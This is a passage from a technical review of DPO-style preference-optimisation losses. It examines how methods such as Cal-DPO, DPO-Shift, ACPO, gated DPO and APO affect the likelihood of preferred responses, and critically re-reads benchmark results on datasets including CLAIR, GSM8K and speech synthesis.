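*mDPO* adds the term $-\log\sigma(r_w-c)$ to the DPO loss, with the threshold $c$ set to zero by default. The term keeps pushing the reward $r_w$ up after it passes the threshold, and at a reward of 2 the push still has about an eighth of its maximum strength. In practice, the term therefore acts more to raise the reward than to hold it at a particular level.

In the experiments, Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on 10,000 pairs of answers to questions about images. On MMHalBench, which tests for invented image content, it scored 2.28 out of 6 with DPO and 2.96 with *mDPO*, and the share of its answers with hallucinations fell from 56% to 42%. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 2.14 with DPO and 2.39 with *mDPO*. However, on a second benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's answers covered fewer of the objects in the images with *mDPO* (67.4%) than with DPO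 (74.1%).

These gains are hard to credit to the threshold, because *mDPO* also trained the model to give the preferred response a higher probability with the original image than with a cropped copy. DPO had scored about the same on MMHalBench with or without images in the training pairs, so teaching the model to use the image may have mattered more than the threshold. The comparison with the cropped copy also adds computation, since the model has to process a second image.

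Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, gave each response a target instead of a threshold. Let $a_w=r_w/\beta$ and $a_l=r_l/\beta$ be the changes in the two log-probabilities since the start of training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(a_w-a_l)+\Big(a_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(a_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the targets are +5 and −5, so the preferred response should become about 148 times as likely and the dispreferred one about 1/148 as likely. The squared terms dominate. At the start they contribute 10 to each incentive weight, compared with 0.5 from the first term.

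Cal-DPO's two weights are equal at the first step, so it can also begin by lowering the probability of both responses. It corrects this quickly because the pull towards a target grows with the distance from it. In the gradient example with $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response loses about 13% of its probability before it starts to rise again, whereas under APO-zero it became about six times less likely. Even if the two gradients point in exactly the same direction and the dispreferred one is 1.5 times as long, the preferred response loses only a little over half its probability before the fall stops. Under APO-zero, it became more than 250,000 times less likely in that case.

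Xiao and colleagues' training curves match this. On UltraFeedback and on the Reddit summaries, the reward for preferred responses fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO. In the UltraFeedback runs, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, DPO cut accuracy on GSM8K from 28.1% to 21.8% and Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. CPO, which includes an SFT term, reached 33.1%, so Cal-DPO's targets aren't needed for much of the recovery.

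Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B with several of these losses. The table gives the share of comparisons with the dataset's preferred response that each model won, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4% | 64.6% |

Here the SFT term made the model worse than plain DPO on both tasks, although it had added 11 points in mathematics. A plausible reason is that a correct solution is worth imitating, while the better of two dialogue replies may still be mediocre. DPO-Positive gained about a point on one task and lost about a point and a half on the other. Xiao and colleagues' own method had the best results, which should therefore be treated with caution.

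Cal-DPO adds one line of code and no new setting, but its targets rest on the strong assumption that every preferred response is equally good, whether it has ten tokens or a thousand. The targets also can't hold for preferred responses in general. If developers sample both responses in each pair from the reference policy, about half of that policy's outputs would count as preferred, and their combined probability, already about one half, can't grow 148-fold. The model can meet the targets only on the responses in the training set. Xiao and colleagues' formula also works with real reward scores in place of the fixed ±1/2, which would allow a different target for each response, but a developer then needs a reward model whose absolute scores are meaningful.

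### A weaker push on the dispreferred response

In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues scale down the dispreferred response's reward by a factor $f$, which either stays fixed or changes linearly between a lower value and 1 during training. In both cases, $f$ doesn't adjust when a preferred response's likelihood starts to fall.

Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the factor $f$ close to 1, because smaller values reduce the margin more. When they evaluated the first-order effect on UltraFeedback test pairs, weakening the downward push reduced the separation between the two responses in 81.7% of them. In the gradient example, with $f=0.95$, the preferred response falls by 0.75 units per step instead of 1, and the gap grows by 2.8 instead of 3. Stopping the fall would require $f=0.8$, and the gap would then grow by only 2.2. Values close to 1 therefore slow displacement but don't stop it, at least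 when the gradients overlap this much.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B and report that DPO-Shift beat DPO on MT-Bench and in direct comparisons of the models' answers. Models trained with DPO-Shift ranked held-out pairs correctly only slightly less often than those trained with DPO.

*Rethinking DPO* proposed a different limit on the dispreferred response, called Bounded-DPO. In the dispreferred response's reward, it replaces the current probability with a mixture

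$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. However unlikely the dispreferred response becomes, the mixture never drops below $1-\lambda$ times the reference probability. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, pushing it down can therefore add at most 0.693 to the margin. If the preferred response is no more likely than under the reference, the loss can't go below 0.405, and to get lower the model has to make the preferred response more likely. Limiting one response thus puts pressure on the other.

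### Adjusting the push during training

The 2026 methods choose the strength of the downward push from the state of the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, developed theirs for models that process images and text. They multiply the dispreferred response's reward by

$$\hat\alpha=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r_w-\tau}{r_l},\,0,\,1\Big),\qquad \tau=0.1\,\big(|y_w|+|y_l|\big)$$

where clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a target margin that grows with the length of the responses. The optimiser treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant. If $r_l$ is negative and the margin is still below the target, the multiplier is 1 and the loss equals DPO's. Beyond the target it shrinks. For two ten-token responses the target is 2, so at rewards of 0.5 and −3 the multiplier is 0.5. In training, Huang and colleagues kept it between 0.3 and 0.95.

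As the formula is written, this relaxation comes very late for long answers. Two 100-token responses have a target margin of 20, and at that margin the weight on DPO's gradient has already fallen to about two billionths of its maximum. The effect must therefore come mostly from short answers, the upper limit of 0.95, and pairs where the dispreferred response has become more likely than under the reference. In those pairs, the formula gives a negative number until the preferred reward passes the target, so clipping sets the multiplier to its lowest value.

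Huang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 on 320,000 pairs. Under DPO, the preferred responses' average reward rose early, then declined to about +2, while under ACPO it settled near +10. Both values are positive, so on average neither run shows likelihood displacement in the formal sense. ACPO instead prevented the reward from falling after its early rise. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, DPO lowered the model's score from 88.5 to 86.9, and ACPO raised it to 89.2. DPO-Shift with a fixed factor of 0.95 did almost as well as ACPO, at 89.0. On the 8-billion-parameter version, DPO-Shift scored 86.9 and ACPO scored 89.3, so ACPO's adaptive rule may be more reliable. The training data are SenseTime's own, which makes the result hard to check.

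*Gradient-Gated DPO*, from May 2026, weakens the push when the dispreferred response is already very unlikely, which is where squeezing is worst. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-g\,r_l\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities. The gate $g$ is 0.92 when $s=0.15$, 0.5 when $s=0.10$ and 0.08 when $s=0.05$. A second version sets $s$ to the probability that separates the response's least likely tenth of tokens from the rest, with a threshold of 0.005, and its gate never drops below 0.44. Both versions also make the loss fall more slowly as the dispreferred response drops, so the upward push on the preferred response lasts longer. The extra training time is under 5%.

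The main test used Pythia-410M, trained for five epochs on about 5,000 pairs of Anthropic dialogues. The table gives average changes in log-probability. "Preferred" includes rewordings of the preferred responses, and "unrelated" covers answers to other questions and random strings of words.

| Loss | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
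| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated Cal-DPO | +7.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |

Gating reversed the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, but so did Cal-DPO (2024). Adding the gate to Cal-DPO changed little. DPO-Shift barely helped, as the gradient example would suggest for a factor near 1. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a separate test of thresholds, with the same model and training budget, DPO lowered the preferred responses by 4.8 and gating raised them by 3.5.

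Across four models and two datasets, gated DPO always raised the likelihood of the preferred responses. The benefit depended on how much plain DPO had reduced that likelihood. With LLaMA-7B, plain DPO lowered it by only 0.06 on the dialogues and raised it by 1.1 on UltraFeedback. The evidence on response quality is weak. Gated models beat their ungated versions 52% to 69% of the time, but each pair of models was compared on only 30 prompts, the judge had to pick the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer, and both kinds of model often got stuck repeating words.

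Reward calibration, which Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), adjusts the gradients directly. At each step it estimates the lengths of the two responses' gradients and rescales the pushes so that the ratio of the upward push to the downward one equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale. In the gradient example this is $3/2=1.5$. DPO's ratio is 1, so the method multiplies the upward push by 1.22 and the downward one by 0.82. The value of the loss doesn't change, and the method works with nearly any preference loss.

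To first order, for a pair at the middle of the band, the preferred response's likelihood never falls and the dispreferred one's never rises. Both changes are proportional to $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The likelihoods of two near-identical refusals with $\rho=0.99$ would therefore hardly change. That is probably safer than DPO's behaviour on such pairs, but the model also learns little from them. In practice the guarantee is looser, because Chen and colleagues measure only the output layer's gradients and smooth the ratios over many steps. These shortcuts keep the added training time small, at 11.4 hours instead of 11 for Mistral-7B.

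In the reported results for Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated run had collapsed. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, which is about what guessing would give. For losses that were already working, such as SimPO, the average changed by 0.01. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO improved from 44.8 to 45.3. Calibration seems mainly to prevent bad runs, with little benefit to runs that already work. The exception is Pythia-2.8B, where the calibrated DPO model had a win rate of 70.6% on open-ended prompts, with DeepSeek V3.2 as judge.

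### What the methods assume about the preferred response

The table shows how the losses differ on the three example policies. DPO gives all three a loss of 0.223. The table uses $\beta=1$, one-token responses, weights of 1 for the SFT term and the DPO-Positive penalty, a threshold of 0, $f=0.9$ for DPO-Shift, $\lambda=0.5$ for Bounded-DPO and the first version of the gate.

| Loss | Reference | A: preferred up, dispreferred down | B: both down | C: both up |
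|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an SFT term | 2.996 | 1.833 | 3.442 | 0.957 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.486 | 0.223 |
| DPO with mDPO's threshold | 1.386 | 0.629 | 1.476 | 0.412 |
| Cal-DPO | 1.193 | 0.298 | 5.479 | 1.831 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.237 | 0.274 | 0.220 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.318 | 0.865 | 0.206 |
| Gated DPO | 0.693 | 0.388 | 1.235 | 0.213 |

B scores worst of the three under every method, and only DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift still score it above no training. DPO-Positive rests on the weakest assumption about quality, that the preferred response shouldn't become less likely. The SFT term and mDPO's threshold rest on the assumption that it should become more likely, and they favour C, where the dispreferred response also becomes more likely. Only Cal-DPO penalises C for that second increase, because it sets a target level for each response.

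DPO-Shift and reward calibration only change the balance between raising the preferred response's likelihood and lowering the dispreferred one's. Under DPO-Shift, the gradients determine whether the preferred response becomes more likely, while reward calibration aims to keep it from becoming less likely. Gating is meant to protect the preferred response from a side effect, but it can also actively promote that response, because when the gate is nearly closed, the loss is close to $-\log\sigma(r_w)$, which is mDPO's threshold term. The same happens in ACPO when its multiplier is small.

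Making the preferred response more likely is a mistake if the model already writes better answers than that response. APO-down deliberately lowers the likelihood of both responses, but none of the methods in the table has a setting that does this. A developer who uses one of them on data from weaker models may therefore prevent benign displacement.

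## Anchored and unanchored objectives compared on four datasets

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of four datasets to find out how the best loss depends on the data. They tried five objectives on each dataset: DPO, the paired version of KTO, SFT on the preferred responses, APO-zero (which raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one) and APO-down (which lowers both).

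### Four datasets from the same prompts

All four datasets use the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They differ in who wrote the two responses and in how one came to be preferred. The table also gives two measures of how similar paired responses are: the number of tokens that appear in both as a share of those that appear in either, and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

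| Dataset | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Shared tokens | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Llama's better answer, by GPT-4 Turbo's judgement | Llama's other answer | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy | Other models' better answer, by UltraFeedback's ratings | Other models' worse answer | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
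| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |

CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions) prompts GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve" a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying everything that needs no correction. In one example, Llama had counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the number but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so not every change is a correction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed the length too much. After filtering, the on-policy set had 32,000 pairs and the others had 29,000 each.

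The argument for small changes is that a pair doesn't show why one response won. If the better answer is also longer, warmer in tone and differently formatted, training rewards all of those features. Stronger Preferred is a control for this, because its preferred responses also come from GPT-4 Turbo but can differ from the rejected ones in any way.

### The benchmark and the best scores

The main test was MixEval-Hard. For *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) collected two million questions that people had asked on the web and matched them with similar questions from existing benchmarks, which have known answers. The hard version has 1,000 questions, chosen mainly because models tend to get them wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks each response against the known answer. The resulting ranking of models has a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's. However, that figure comes from models of very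 different ability, and it doesn't show that the test can distinguish between versions of one model.

Ni and colleagues replace the questions from time to time so that developers can't overfit to them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the June and August 2024 versions, on which the untrained model scored 41.45% and 40.5%. They trained for 18 epochs with $\beta=0.1$ and tested the checkpoint from each epoch. The table shows the best checkpoint's gain in percentage points, first for June and then for August.

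| Dataset | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 1.10 / 4.30 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 0.80 / 4.65 | **2.70 / 4.80** |
| On-policy | 4.00 / 5.20 | 2.45 / 5.05 | 0.65 / 4.20 | **4.65 / 5.35** | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 2.15 / 4.65 | 0.95 / 2.70 | **7.65 / 5.95** | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.20 / 2.25 | **2.45 / 5.05** | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

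Two entries look wrong. The best June score for SFT on off-policy data is −1.95, but it can't be lower than the average over the same checkpoints, which was published as −1.63. For Stronger Preferred, APO-zero did better than APO-down in June but far worse in August. APO-zero's average also fell from −2.72 to −12.02, while APO-down's rose from −12.51 to 0.16. The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two August rows.

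The June results fit the rule for choosing an anchor. APO-down did best on the off-policy data, where weaker models wrote most of the preferred responses. APO-zero did best on CLAIR, where the preferred responses improve on Llama's own, and narrowly best on the on-policy data, where the preferred response is only slightly better than Llama's usual answer. On Stronger Preferred, SFT did best and every contrastive loss lowered the score.

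D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say the gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of a 17-point gap to GPT-4 Turbo. Ni and colleagues list a gap of exactly 17 points, with Llama at 45.6% and GPT-4 Turbo at 62.6%. If the 17 points came from there, the gap starts at 45.6% but the gain starts at 41.45%. From 41.45%, the gap to 62.6% is about 21 points, and the training closed 36% of it.

More than half of the June gain came from trivia questions. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' breakdown, the best model's accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2% on the 267 questions from TriviaQA, but fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on the 231 from MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge. The best models from the other three datasets also got worse on the MMLU questions. Training on 29,000 revised answers is unlikely to have taught the model enough new facts to explain the TriviaQA gain. It may instead have learned to state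 what it already knew in a form that the grader accepts, but nobody has checked this.

### What the likelihood curves explain

The likelihood curves for held-out pairs start at different levels depending on the dataset. Llama gives its own answers a high likelihood, so both responses start high in the on-policy data and low in the off-policy data. In CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, the dispreferred response starts high and the preferred one low. On CLAIR, training widened the margin between the implicit rewards, but the dispreferred original answer remained more likely than its preferred revision throughout.

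D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO's results correlate most with APO-down's, which they explain by noting that DPO's rewards started out like APO-zero's but ended up like APO-down's. The June version fits this explanation, since DPO on CLAIR gained 0.55 points, much nearer to APO-down's −1.05 than to APO-zero's 7.65. In the August version, however, DPO on CLAIR gained 5.05, much nearer to APO-zero's 5.95 than to APO-down's −1.20. Both versions tested checkpoints from the same training runs, so the likelihoods can't account for the change.

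The results on CLAIR and Stronger Preferred are a second reason not to judge a model by its likelihood curves. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that the likelihoods moved in very similar ways on these two datasets, although CLAIR produced the best model in the study and Stronger Preferred produced most of the worst. They attribute the contrast to the content of the pairs, because the losses exploit any difference between two responses, and many of the differences in Stronger Preferred have little to do with quality.

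### Whether more control gives better models

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that objectives that give more control over training lead to better performance. Contextual AI, the company where several of them worked, advertised roughly twice the improvement of conventional methods. That was about right in June, when APO-zero on CLAIR gained 7.65 points and DPO on the on-policy data gained 4.00, but in August the same two gained 5.95 and 5.20.

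On every dataset except Stronger Preferred, where DPO did badly in both months, the better APO variant's lead over DPO was smaller in August. It fell from 7.10 points to 0.90 on CLAIR, from 1.60 to 0.50 on the off-policy data and from 0.65 to 0.15 on the on-policy data. With about 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 45%, a single score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so none of these three August leads is distinguishable from chance. The choice of dataset also mattered less in August, when the best objective for each of the four datasets gave gains between 4.80 and 5.95 points.

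Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by its test score flatters every method, and flatters erratic runs most. If a run's checkpoints scattered at random around their average, the best of 18 would lie about 1.8 standard deviations above it. For APO-zero on CLAIR in June, that alone would be worth 3.6 points. The averages over all checkpoints avoid this problem:

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
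|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | −0.74 / 2.85 | −1.99 / 1.26 | 0.64 / 3.52 |
| On-policy | 0.56 / 2.71 | 0.02 / 2.19 | 1.60 / 3.06 |
| CLAIR | −1.68 / 2.77 | 2.93 / 4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |

One of the two APO variants beats DPO in every row, in both months, which is the best support for anchoring in this experiment. But for the on-policy data it is APO-down, not the variant that the rule recommends. Taking whichever variant did better also gives APO two attempts against DPO's one. (The experiment reports a single training run for each combination, so we don't know how much a repeat would differ.)

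Anchored objectives that didn't suit the data did worse on MixEval-Hard than DPO, which has no anchor. On CLAIR, even the best APO-down checkpoint scored below the starting model, while DPO gained a little in June and a lot in August. On the off-policy data, the average APO-zero checkpoint scored more than a point below DPO's in both months. DPO was never the best method, but it is less risky for a developer who can't tell how the model compares with its data.

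D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also ran a comparison that incidentally tests how much the loss itself contributed. They tried a version of APO-zero that treats each response as a separate training example. Because APO-zero is already a sum of one term per response, this version has the same loss over the whole dataset, up to a constant. On the on-policy data it performed about as well as the paired version, with best gains of 4.35 and 5.60. On CLAIR its best gains were only 1.40 and 3.20, compared with 7.65 and 5.95 for the paired version.

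The way examples were batched may be the cause. When a revision and its original are in the same batch, their effects on the probability of the text they share largely cancel, but when they are in different batches, one update raises that probability and another lowers it. This is an inference, and the unpaired run also made more updates per epoch, but it suggests that much of the record score depended on details other than the anchor.

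The methods rank differently again on the second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested only the two best checkpoints from each run because of the benchmark's cost. With off-policy data, DPO gained 2.94 points and APO-down 2.40. APO-down on the on-policy data gained the most, 7.63 points, while APO-zero on CLAIR gained 5.08. SFT on Stronger Preferred gained 6.99, but its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubt the benchmark's length correction in such cases, because a model that always writes long answers provides no evidence of how good its short ones would be.

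### Minimal contrast and displacement

CLAIR's success seems to contradict the finding of Razin and colleagues that similar pairs cause the largest drops in the preferred response's likelihood. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, warns that DPO can make preferred responses less likely, especially when the two responses barely differ. The model's developers used DPO-Positive and selected pairs whose responses differed clearly enough. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes the literature as split between methods that maximise the difference in quality within a pair and methods that keep differences small.

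The strongest evidence in favour of small differences between paired responses is the failure of the Stronger Preferred dataset. SFT, which uses only the preferred responses, gained more on that dataset than on CLAIR in both months, so GPT-4 Turbo's own answers were worth imitating, and the damage must have come from contrasting them with Llama's.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, found something similar with pairs of answers from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. When they always labelled the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, as preferred, DPO lowered Llama-3.2-1B's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model chose the winner in each of the same pairs, the win rate rose to 20.0%. Gemma's answers differed from Mistral's in style, for example in using more emojis, and the trained models picked up these differences. For models that process images and text,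 *VaPR* (2025) matches the two responses in style and length so that DPO learns from differences in content.

Pairing similar answers isn't enough by itself, though. Huang and Goyal also selected pairs from Llama-2-7B's own answers. Selecting pairs with a large difference in reward relative to the distance between the answers, measured by edits and by the gap in log-probability, raised the win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%. Selecting only for the smallest distance raised it to 14.8%. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) likewise reports that pairs with nearly equal rewards train poorly, although none of its pairings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

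In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation, which is that the quality of the preferred response matters most. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had only been through SFT. When they kept the dispreferred responses at the lowest quality and improved the preferred ones, the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the preferred responses at the highest quality and varied the dispreferred ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. This could explain why CLAIR beat the on-policy pairs, which are nearly as similar but include no response written by a stronger model, but it can't explain why Stronger Preferred did so badly.

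None of these papers reports CHES scores, the similarity measure that predicted displacement, for CLAIR's pairs. Any reconciliation is therefore an inference, but several facts suggest the conflict is smaller than it first appears.

The two responses in CLAIR's pairs are far from identical, sharing 43% of their tokens and differing by over 1,000 character edits. Razin and colleagues also found that edit distance doesn't predict displacement. High CHES scores often come with a longer dispreferred response. In the restaurant example, the preferred revision is longer, and if that is typical, CLAIR's scores could be fairly low.

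The pairs also differ in how much the model can gain from them. Most pairs in the refusal experiment contained two refusals, so learning which one was preferred had little benefit. A CLAIR revision may share as much text with its original, but GPT-4 Turbo made the changes to improve the answer, so the benefit of learning from them can outweigh the side effect.

Finally, the two experiments measured different kinds of harm. Razin and colleagues counted refusals, and the probability a refusal loses can go to compliance with an unsafe request. MixEval-Hard measures correct answers to factual and reasoning questions. A model can word a correct answer in many ways, so DPO on CLAIR may well have caused displacement that was mostly benign on this test. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test refusals, so their results don't show whether minimal revisions would be safe there. The researchers suggest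 making versions of CLAIR with increasingly heavy revisions to find out how much change works best.

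## Whether holding likelihood up makes a better model

The case for anchored losses is that a loss can control whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely, and that this control produces a better model. Many training curves support the first claim. Most of the evidence for the second comes from people testing their own methods, as in the four-dataset experiment, and they may tune those methods more carefully than the rival ones. Comparisons by outsiders are a better test, but most use small models and few record likelihood and quality in the same runs.

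### Twenty losses on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 other preference losses. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each loss, using preference pairs built from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. The data, optimiser and learning rate stayed the same, and each loss used its published default settings. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test problems for the most relevant losses. ORPO combines SFT with a preference term and has no reference policy.

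| Loss | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.0134 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.0189 |
| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.0614 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | +2.40 | 0.0934 |
| CPO | 51.43% | +1.67 | 0.2187 |
| KTO | 50.48% | +0.71 | 0.6211 |
| DPO | 49.76% | | |
| APO | 48.07% | −1.70 | 0.3175 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With nineteen comparisons, some differences could look significant by chance, so Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19, which gives 0.0026. By that standard, no loss beat DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. DPO-Positive's gain would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. Li doesn't say which variant of APO the study used. If it was APO-down, a deficit would be unsurprising, because correct solutions to mathematics problems are worth imitating.

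Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the test is too weak to show that. With five runs per loss and a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, a difference must be roughly six points to pass the corrected threshold. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, which doesn't fit these numbers. The ordinary 95% interval for the difference is about −5.4 to +2.0 points for APO and about +0.8 to +6.9 for DPO-Positive. The results rule out a very large benefit from either loss, but DPO-Positive could still have a useful one.

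Raising the preferred response's likelihood may help on this task. ORPO, DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and CPO all encourage this, and they ranked first, second, fifth and sixth out of 20 losses. This fits Pang and colleagues' experiment, in which an SFT term added 11 points on the same benchmark. But such groupings are easy to find after seeing the results, and IPO, which does not add this encouragement, came fourth. Li also did not measure likelihoods, so it is unknown which of these losses kept the preferred solutions likely.

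Cal-DPO may have trained more normally than Li suggests. Li calls its training pathological because the loss was between 10 and 45. But at β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's two squared terms add 50 to the loss before training begins, so a loss in that range could mean that the model was moving towards its targets.

A seeding fault is a more serious problem. The five runs of each loss were supposed to see the data in different orders, but the training code never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, which suggests the runs were copies of one another. Yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for every loss and does not explain how identical training led to different scores. If some of the runs were copies, the p-values have little meaning.

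Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. The correction lowered DPO's accuracy from 51.2% in the original main comparison to 49.1%, a drop larger than APO's deficit. The five methods did not include APO or DPO-Positive.

### The reversal at seven billion parameters

Model size changed the ranking too. The 1.5B figures below come from the corrected runs. Li used LoRA for the 7B model instead of training all its weights, but a check at 3B suggests this made little difference.

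| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, accepting any answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SFT and KTO, which both raise the likelihood of the preferred response, beat DPO at 1.5B parameters but lost to it at 7B. SFT barely raised the 7B model's accuracy from its starting 75.8%. Part of the reversal comes from formatting, since SimPO dropped from first place to third when the scorer accepted answers in any format. DPO still beat SFT and KTO under either scoring rule.

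Li didn't run APO or DPO-Positive at 7B, so DPO-Positive's lead at 1.5B is weak evidence of how it would perform at that size. The choice of method mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5B, five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems. Their averages on three general reasoning benchmarks differed by 0.47 points.

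### Small chat models

Yao and colleagues invented the hinge version of APO-zero but not APO-zero itself, so their comparison of APO-zero with DPO is an outside test. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs, about eight hours per model on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
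|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-zero with a hinge | 36.0% | 17.1% |

The standard deviation of the win rates is about 1.7 points, so DPO and APO-zero are indistinguishable, and neither clearly improved the model. Both scored below the starting model after the adjustment for length, which suggests that their small raw gains came from longer answers. Yao and colleagues did little tuning, but their experiment shows that switching from DPO to APO-zero need not change much. They did not track likelihoods, so the experiment cannot show whether displacement occurred.

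### Speech synthesis

Vu and colleagues' speech experiments are more informative because they measured both likelihood and quality. The earlier likelihood results came from CosyVoice trained on real recordings. They also trained a second model, GPT-SoVITS, and used speech from a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, as an alternative source of preferred responses. They measured intelligibility by word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong. Each cell in the table gives the error rate on two test sets, LibriTTS and SEED, with the change in the preferred speech's log-likelihood per token in brackets. All runs used β = 0.1.

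| Model and preferred speech | Before training | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 / 4.27 | 4.59 / 6.33 (−0.348) | 3.73 / 3.70 (+0.083) |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 / 4.27 | 3.27 / 2.60 (−0.318) | 3.32 / 2.65 (+0.152) |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 / 4.27 | 18.12 / 5.25 (−0.685) | 11.78 / 3.83 (+0.138) |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 / 4.27 | 7.54 / 4.46 (−0.033) | 6.73 / 4.00 (+0.235) |

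APO-zero made fewer errors than DPO in six of the eight comparisons, and the other two differed by only 0.05 points. APO-zero improved on the untrained model in seven of the eight cases, while DPO did so in three. NCA (noise contrastive alignment), another loss that acts on each response separately, gave similar results to APO-zero on CosyVoice with recordings. These are single estimates without error bars, but they are good evidence that the choice of loss matters for this task.

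These results are weaker evidence that likelihood is the reason. With Qwen3-TTS as the source, CosyVoice improved equally under DPO and APO-zero, although DPO made the preferred speech less likely and APO-zero made it more likely. With recordings as the source, APO-zero raised the likelihood of the preferred speech in GPT-SoVITS, but the model's error rate on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%.

Whether DPO does damage may depend on the quality of the preferred speech. CosyVoice can learn from speech only after converting it into its own tokens, which removes most of the recordings' advantage in intelligibility over the model's own output. Speech from Qwen3-TTS keeps its advantage after conversion. DPO harmed CosyVoice when the preferred speech was hardly more intelligible than the model's own, and matched APO-zero when the preferred speech was clearly more intelligible. APO-zero's benefit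 in this model therefore came mostly from avoiding damage.

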